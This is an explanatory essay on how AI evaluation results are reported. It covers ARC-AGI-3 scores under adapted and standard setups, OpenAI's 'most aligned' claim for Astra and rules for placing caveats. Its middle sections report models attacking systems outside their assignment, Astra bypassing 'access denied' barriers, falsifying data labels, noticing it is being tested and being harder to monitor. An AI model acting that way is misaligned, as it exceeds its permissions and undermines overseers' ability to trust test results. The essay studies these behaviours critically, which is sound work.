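The table in OpenAI's launch post lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol. A footnote discloses that Astra used the adapted setup and Sol the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. In March, the best model on the official leaderboard scored 0.5%.

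### An adapted setup or a common one

OpenAI had argued for the adapted setup before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in ARC Prize's setup at the time, Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and began losing its oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

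A person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The adapted score is therefore a better guide to what customers can get from the model. The adapted run, which scored 99.9%, also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%.

The argument for a common setup is that without one, nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the model. Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with software that researchers had built around a few of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. A high score can therefore reflect the work of whoever designed the setup and may not carry over to new games.

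OpenAI's two settings are less open to this objection because they are general features that any customer can use. OpenAI says they don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But scores near 100% are also a poor way to compare models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its SDK, another general-purpose setup, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Such a result means much more on private games than on public ones, since ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

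Testing every model with the same setup can still give some models an advantage. If one company trains its models to rely on private reasoning and another trains them to write good notes, a setup that keeps only the notes will favor the second company. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the setup for each.

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, show why both are useful. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100.00%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 Astra earned its perfect score on the setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 led with 79% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. With only 55 games, the nine-point gap could partly reflect which games are in the set. But the standard setup can still measure progress, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra already has the maximum score on the adapted one.

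### What the scores show about human-level reasoning

The adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. In that setup, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is good evidence that Astra can learn such games in fewer moves than a typical person who succeeds at them.

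Astra's 62.7% is more impressive than it looks. A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would get the same score, so 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra solved that share of the games. An average person would also score below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and the private games are harder for people. If that estimate is right, Astra probably outscored the average tester even in the standard setup.

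Both results are about learning small games efficiently, meaning in few moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the scoring doesn't count computation, so a model can think for any length of time before acting. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, assuming one attempt at each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Matching people's efficiency also doesn't show that a model reasons as they do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that even a similar sequence of moves would not show that the model had learned the same abstractions.

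OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went much further at the launch, suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the model that brought artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had reached AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It pointed out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world problems.

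The scores of 99.9% and 100% therefore support the claim that, with OpenAI's memory features, these models can learn unfamiliar, rule-based games at least as efficiently as people. The scores of 62.7% and 70.3% support a weaker claim, that the models can learn many such games using only their own notes. To claim general human-level reasoning, OpenAI would need evidence from very different tasks, including ones where the goal is unclear or the rules can change.

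### The test behind "most aligned"

The 0% comes from a test that OpenAI built after an incident in July 2026, when its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. In ExploitGym, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. For the new test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and hid a second flag in nearby systems outside the assignment. These decoys, or honeypots, took effort to break into but were easier than the assigned targets. A well-aligned model should leave them alone, even if it repeatedly fails at the assigned task.

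According to OpenAI's system card, Astra never attacked a honeypot, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Sol attacked a honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. The launch post gives 48% for Sol, perhaps because it reports each model's best result at any level of effort. OpenAI ran this whole group of tests without production safeguards, but the post mentions this only for Sol, which might suggest that Astra had them.

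The card's account of how the test relates to training is fairly reassuring. OpenAI says it didn't create honeypot training tasks to target this test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. It did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks, and it wanted to see whether the effect would carry over. The details of the test were therefore new to Astra, but OpenAI had trained Astra against the general kind of behavior the test measures. According to the card, OpenAI built two related tests after Astra's training had finished. The card doesn't say when OpenAI built the honeypot test.

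In one of those two tests, Astra encountered barriers such as "access denied" errors during office work. It tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. This is a big improvement, but a headline of "19%" would have given a very different impression from "0%".

### What zero failures can show

OpenAI's description of the honeypot test doesn't include the number of runs. In the same test, OpenAI found that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases. That rate implies more than 400 runs, because even a single case in 400 would be 0.25%, which rounds to 0.3%.

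The number of runs matters because a model that misbehaves occasionally can easily pass a short test. As with Pieces Technologies' summaries, n clean runs leave a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the true failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The true failure rate could still be about 10% after 30 clean runs, 3% after 100, and 0.75% after 400.

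This assumes the runs are independent. If the 400 runs were 20 attempts at each of 20 problems, and whether Astra attacks depended entirely on the problem, the test would contain only 20 independent observations and the upper limit would be about 14%. Sol's high rate makes chance an implausible explanation for the difference between the models, but it doesn't lower the upper limit on Astra's rate.

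The limit also applies only to runs like the ones in the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports an example in the same system card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015% for the second version. The observed rate in the first version was about 11 times that limit, although the two versions differed only in the prompt.

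A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is closer to the honeypot scenario. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%), a rate the 0% result gave no reason to expect. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

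These results may not predict real behavior either, because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 12% is less alarming. The same doubt applies to good behavior. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

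### Three versions of the claim

OpenAI described Astra's alignment differently in three documents:

| Document | Claim | Limits stated alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model"; "our most aligned model" | Sol ran without production safeguards |
| Safety overview | "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | None in the same paragraph |
| System card, as revised | "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Awareness of being tested limits what the results show |

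The honeypot test can't support the claim about the world, because OpenAI published no results for other companies' models. The launch post compares Astra with rivals on a test of safe computer use. Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. This evidence is relevant but comes from a single test that OpenAI designed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the more modest comparison with Sol and supports it with a broader test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so Astra's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a monitor can miss misbehavior, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

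On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. According to the change log, the revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training and how the honeypot test relates to training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also expanded on the limitations. The section now warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the failures that remain and the limits of monitoring. For the honeypot test, the card adds that two planted services in unusually hard problems provide "limited evidence about other tasks".

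This statement accurately describes what the test shows, but it is in a long technical document. The 0% figure appears near the top of the launch post without the statement.

### How outside readers responded

Some outside researchers objected to the word "aligned". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that monitoring and test awareness were too uncertain for any company to call its model the "most aligned". Gavin Leech, another researcher, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to write "benchmark-aligned" if that was all they meant.

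Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the 0%. He was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehavior had fallen from high rates to almost none. He thought OpenAI might have suppressed those behaviors without changing what caused them, or that Astra might have learned to expect graders to catch more kinds of cheating. He still guessed that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvement came from general techniques OpenAI had been developing since long before the Hugging Face incident. Chen also pointed to gains on a wider range of tests and conceded that the system card should have explained the sources of the improvement better.

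The honeypot test alone can't settle this disagreement, because a model could score 0% either by respecting boundaries or by recognizing the trap. But recognizing the trap doesn't fully explain the result, since OpenAI found that Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed and still attacked it about half the time. Astra responds to such situations differently from Sol, and the coding tasks suggest that the difference extends beyond honeypots. To find out whether Astra respects boundaries or only avoids getting caught, researchers would need realistic tests in which the model has no reason to expect that anyone will notice a violation.

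## Rules for wording results and placing caveats

In 2026, several groups published guidance on AI evaluation that could help keep headline numbers, such as OpenAI's 0%, together with their limits. Most of it covers what evaluators should document, with much less on how to word a result or where to put a caveat.

### What the 2026 guidance requires

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for benchmarks that software grades automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's main audience as technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems. The comment period closed on March 31, but an international guide from July still cited the draft. NIST has since released drafts on other aspects of evaluation, including *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August and *Towards Best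 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in November.

Three of the nine practices in AI 800-2 concern results: quantifying uncertainty, sharing the evaluation's details and data, and reporting "qualified claims". *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the advice as giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

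Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this and proposes further qualifications. One is that a single run can't show that an AI agent is reliable. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance of completing each task. Both score about 70% on a single run. Over five runs, the consistent agent completes the same 70 tasks every time, while the other completes only about 17 of the 100 tasks every time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). A company could avoid giving the consistent agent the 30 tasks it fails, but the other agent could fail any task. The comment also recommends stating whether a person will supervise the agent, since 90% accuracy may be enough with supervision and too low without it.

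The Box Commons, an organization that promotes independent credentials for AI agents, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the practice on qualified claims is aimed at technical readers. It argues that insurers and regulators also rely on evaluation results and may not understand a confidence interval.

The July guide, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define the construct before testing, acknowledge what the test leaves out, and check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. It notes that a precise definition limits the claims the results can support, but it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow all its advice on running a test of graduate-level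 science questions and still announce the score as a measure of general reasoning.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), covers some of what the guide leaves out. It recommends that a report should state the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits, and any conflict of interest. In the post's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be the better model.

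Overlapping confidence intervals don't always mean that a difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, scores of 83% and 87% have intervals of 80.6% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. These overlap slightly, but the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), even if the models answered separate sets of questions. A report that compares two models should therefore give an interval for the difference itself, which here is about 1 to 7 points.

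Readers often can't tell which test a score came from. To fix this, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each score through up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any collection that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the subset of items, and the metric. In the paper's example, the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

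They applied this system to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The 96.5% figure may be too high, because the audit relies on databases, and a setting that nobody copied from the original report would probably count as missing. The 51.9% figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

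### Guidance on the claim itself

The most explicit rules for wording apply to randomized trials, in which researchers give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people who don't have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a sentence in which researchers fill in the population and task, the type of AI access, the effect with its interval, the outcome, the comparison group and the study period, then state where the result would need more evidence. A completed version might read: "Among 200 law students drafting a contract, access to this tool raised grades by 6 points out of 100 (95% interval 2 to 10) compared with access to an ordinary legal database, in one two-hour session; the effect on practicing lawyers would need a separate study." According to the guidelines, a claim that won't fit this form probably overreaches.

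Each kind of validity affects what researchers can conclude. If the outcome is a poor measure of skill, they can report that scores rose with AI but not that people became more capable. If the groups with and without AI also differed in other ways, researchers can describe what happened but can't conclude that AI caused it.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "validity case" for AI systems that affect people's opportunities. An institution would state the claim it relies on, supply the evidence and explain the limits. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider its past decisions.

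The main example is a system that predicts how long job applicants will stay. An employer might take a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. Even accurate predictions don't show that the system measures diligence or that rejection is justified. The validity case also covers claims that an interface conveys without words. A green tick beside a chatbot's answer would therefore need evidence, just as the word "verified" would.

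A report can also grade its evidence and state the grade. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception, that could help AI systems escape human control. Three of the team used the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to rate each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient. One "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary ratings made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result, and mostly reasonable ratings made it "highly" plausible or implausible. The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible".

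Published rules like these let a critic dispute a particular rating instead of the whole verdict. But many readers will take the label "weakly plausible" to mean "unlikely", even though Uuk and colleagues explain that it describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. A plain description, such as "some supporting evidence, mostly from artificial tests", wouldn't need that explanation.

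### The parts of a well-scoped claim

These proposals overlap enough to give a practical list. Suppose a company sells Lantern, an invented detector that flags chatbot answers containing statements that a medicine leaflet doesn't support. A reader needs to know seven things about its test:

| Part of the claim | Lantern's test |
|---|---|
| System and version | Lantern 2.1, checking answers from one version of one chatbot |
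| Setup | Lantern sees the question, the leaflet and the answer, and the company set its threshold on other data |
| Items | 1,000 answers to questions about medicine leaflets |
| Scoring rule | The share of unsupported answers that Lantern flags, and the share of its flags that are right |
| Reference label | Two pharmacists compared each answer with the leaflet, and a third settled disagreements |
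| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each percentage |
| Wider inference | None yet to other documents, chatbots or everyday use |

The report should also say who ran the test. For example, CAISI, the NIST center that tests AI models, begins its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with a scope statement that lists its own evaluations and the developer's self-reported results as separate sources.

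The version, the items and the label usually fit in one sentence, and the rest can go in the next sentence or in a table beside the result. The wider inference needs the most care because writers often make it without noticing, by choosing a verb such as "detects" or "understands".

### One result at four strengths

The pharmacists labeled 200 of the 1,000 answers as unsupported. Lantern flagged 160 of those and 70 of the other 800.

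**Agreement with annotators.** "On 1,000 chatbot answers about medicine leaflets, Lantern 2.1 flagged 160 of the 200 that pharmacists had labeled unsupported (80%, 95% interval 74% to 85%), and 70 of the other 800." To support this sentence, the company needs only the labels, the counts and a threshold it chose without using these answers. The sentence would be true even if the pharmacists had mislabeled many answers. The interval assumes that the answers are independent, so it should be wider if many of them concern the same few leaflets.

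**Detection in this dataset.** The company can write "Lantern 2.1 detected 68% of the unsupported answers in this dataset" only if it shows that the labels are right. Suppose more careful checkers reread all 1,000 answers, confirm the 200 labels, and find another 50 unsupported answers that the pharmacists missed, 10 of which Lantern flagged. Lantern therefore caught 170 of 250, or 68%, and 74% of its flags were right, compared with 70% under the original labels. The company should also show that Lantern clearly beats a simple rule such as flagging the longest answers.

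**Detection in similar material.** To claim that "Lantern 2.1 detects most unsupported answers about medicine leaflets and insurance policies, but not about court rulings", a report needs tests with new documents and other chatbots, none of which the company used in development. The tests should use errors that the chatbots made naturally. If Lantern catches 68% of unsupported answers about leaflets, 61% about insurance policies and 35% about court rulings, reporting only the 55% average would hide the failure on court rulings. The claim "detects unsupported statements", with no limit on the material, would need good results on a much wider range of documents.

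**Detection of hallucinations in use.** "In a random sample of 5,000 answers that customers received in June, Lantern 2.1 flagged 60 of the 100 that contained a hallucination (60%, 95% interval 50% to 69%), and 13% of its flags were right." To make this claim, the company needs a sample of real answers from the finished product, and checkers have to read both the flagged and the unflagged ones. If "hallucination" includes false statements, they also need to check sources other than the leaflet, because a leaflet can be out of date. Few flags are right because only 2% of these answers contain a hallucination. A customer who expected the earlier 74% to hold in use would have been badly misled.

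Even this result doesn't show that Lantern makes the chatbot safer. About seven in eight flags are false alarms, so staff might start to ignore flags. To claim a safety benefit, the company would have to compare what happens with and without Lantern.

### Caveats that change the claim

A caveat belongs beside the claim if learning it later would change a reader's conclusion. Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake the model repeats every time. This limit changes what "detects hallucinations" means, so it belongs in the title or the first lines of the abstract. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup but far lower with the standard one. The mention of the adapted setup belongs in the same table cell as the score, because anyone who copies the row will lose a footnote.

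A title has room only to name what the study measured, such as "inconsistent errors" instead of "hallucinations". The abstract should also give the conditions that the main number depends on, such as the use of test items chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

Details belong in a limitations section if they help other researchers repeat the work or could change the result only slightly. These might include how the company recruited its pharmacists, or the results at other thresholds if the conclusion stayed the same.

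Where a caveat belongs can depend on how much it affects the result. *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations. That caveat could go in the limitations section when the model rarely refused, but it needed to appear earlier when refusals made up more than a quarter of the "hallucinations".

Specific caveats are more useful than general ones. "Results may not generalize" applies to almost every evaluation, so readers learn nothing from it about the one they are reading. A law firm that reads "Lantern caught only 35% of unsupported answers about court rulings" would know not to buy Lantern.

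### What readers notice and what survives retelling

The best evidence on whether wording matters comes from medicine, where "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 300 clinical researchers to read either an abstract with spin or a version rewritten without it. All the abstracts reported trials whose main result was not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is small and imprecise, but these readers had the training to discount spin. In the same group's three later trials of health news, published in 2019, spin raised patients' and caregivers'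 ratings by about two points.

Spin in the abstract also tends to spread to press releases. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 press releases and found spin in 47% of them. Spin was far more common when the abstract's conclusion contained it too. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that careful wording in the body of a paper won't make up for a careless abstract.

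News stories often drop caveats. In *Claims of Causality in Health News* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases. They randomly assigned some releases to have headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, some to have an explicit caveat about cause and effect, and some to have both. When a release actually included the caveat, about 20% of the resulting news stories included one, compared with none when it didn't. When a release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% otherwise.

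These comparisons depend on which releases followed the instructions, and many did not. Comparing the groups as originally assigned gives much smaller differences (15% and 10% for caveats, 56% and 52% for headlines). Still, the results support stating the limit in the main claim rather than in a separate warning, because at least four in five news stories dropped the warning.

AI summaries can also drop the limits on a study's findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if, for example, it turned "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". Some models did this in 26% to 73% of their summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

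According to the abstract, AI summaries were also nearly five times more likely than human experts' summaries to contain broad generalizations. This comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which isn't a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate. Newer models may also do better. But the tendency to overgeneralize gives writers a reason to put the population in the main clause. "Lantern flagged 80% of unsupported answers about leaflets" is harder to overgeneralize than the same sentence without "about leaflets", even if a paragraph about leaflets follows.

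A lost qualifier can matter more than a wrong number. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a clinical summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". Even if every other word in the summary is right, a doctor might withhold the best treatment.

### The danger of claiming too little

Caveats can also mislead. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman argued that researchers trying to resist hype about language technology had made misleading claims about its limits. One example is a 2017 study of reading-comprehension systems, whose scores fell sharply when researchers added a distracting sentence to the passage. Later systems did much better on the same test, but papers kept citing the study as evidence about the technology in general.

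Bowman thought underclaiming harmed researchers' credibility, which they need when they warn about present harms such as biased screening of job applicants. It also leaves people less prepared for more capable systems. The argument has become stronger as progress has sped up, because a statement about what AI can't do may now be out of date within months.

Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, as "weakly implausible". Their review appeared in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025. A month earlier, Apollo Research had reported that GPT-6 Astra often mentioned being tested. That concerns only one part of situational awareness, but quoting the rating without the mid-2025 cutoff would give a poor picture of current models. Uuk and colleagues warn that such assessments may lag behind the technology. They also report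 that the rating would be "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could be "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring, which is a good reason not to quote it alone.

One reply to Bowman is that companies have far more money and motive to overstate results than researchers have to understate them, so extra caution is the safer error. This is true of claims such as "hallucination-free", where a customer may be hurt by believing too much, but not of tests for dangerous abilities. If a model can help with a cyberattack, it is less cautious to play down the result because the test was artificial.

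Stating the scope of a result precisely prevents both overstatement and understatement. A report should say "the best system tested in 2017 failed on this task" rather than "language models can't do this", because the first statement stays true when a better system arrives. Successes need the same precision. If Lantern has passed good tests on leaflets and insurance policies, describing it only as "agreeing with some annotators" would understate the evidence. Reports should state the strongest claim that their evidence supports, with the model version and date, and should drop old caveats when new tests have answered them.

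### Costs and incentives

Careful wording takes very little time, but gathering evidence for a stronger claim can take a lot of work. If each answer takes five minutes to check, reading all 5,000 answers in Lantern's last test would take about 417 hours. The company could instead check all 460 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the rest in about 122 hours. But that sample would contain only about nine missed hallucinations, so the interval for the share of hallucinations Lantern catches would run from roughly 44% to 76%. A company that can't do the full check can still report the sample's result with its wider interval.

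*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* demands much more, including preregistration and enough participants to compare different groups of users. It acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet these requirements, but argues against a lighter version because the requirements depend on one another. For instance, preregistration gives weak protection if researchers don't disclose all their outcomes. The paper suggests templates and calculators to reduce the work. Reuel and colleagues go further by collecting most of the information automatically, since forms that evaluators fill in by hand have not caught on.

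Recording a temperature setting or a prompt costs almost nothing, so money doesn't explain every omission. Reuel and colleagues compared what developers and outside evaluators had reported on the same models and benchmarks. They found that the developers had supplied 0.0% of the basic reproducibility settings and the outside evaluators 16.6%. Both figures are poor, and the databases may have missed some disclosures. But the developers could have supplied the settings most easily, because they already knew them.

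Developers also have a commercial reason to leave the scope vague. An advertisement saying that Lantern "flagged 80% of the answers that pharmacists labeled unsupported" looks weak beside a rival's "detects hallucinations with 97% accuracy", even if Lantern is the better product. Advertisers have a duty to substantiate their claims, but that limits vagueness only when a regulator acts. Buyers can respond sooner by asking both companies for the same seven items and refusing to compare numbers until both have supplied them. Journals and conferences could ask reviewers to check the title and abstract against the test.

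The incentive to exaggerate may also be weaker than many writers assume. In the press-release study, about 55% of releases received news coverage whether or not the researchers had assigned them headlines and claims that matched the evidence. This result comes from health research and may not apply to AI model launches, but it gives press offices little reason to think that an accurate headline will reduce their coverage.
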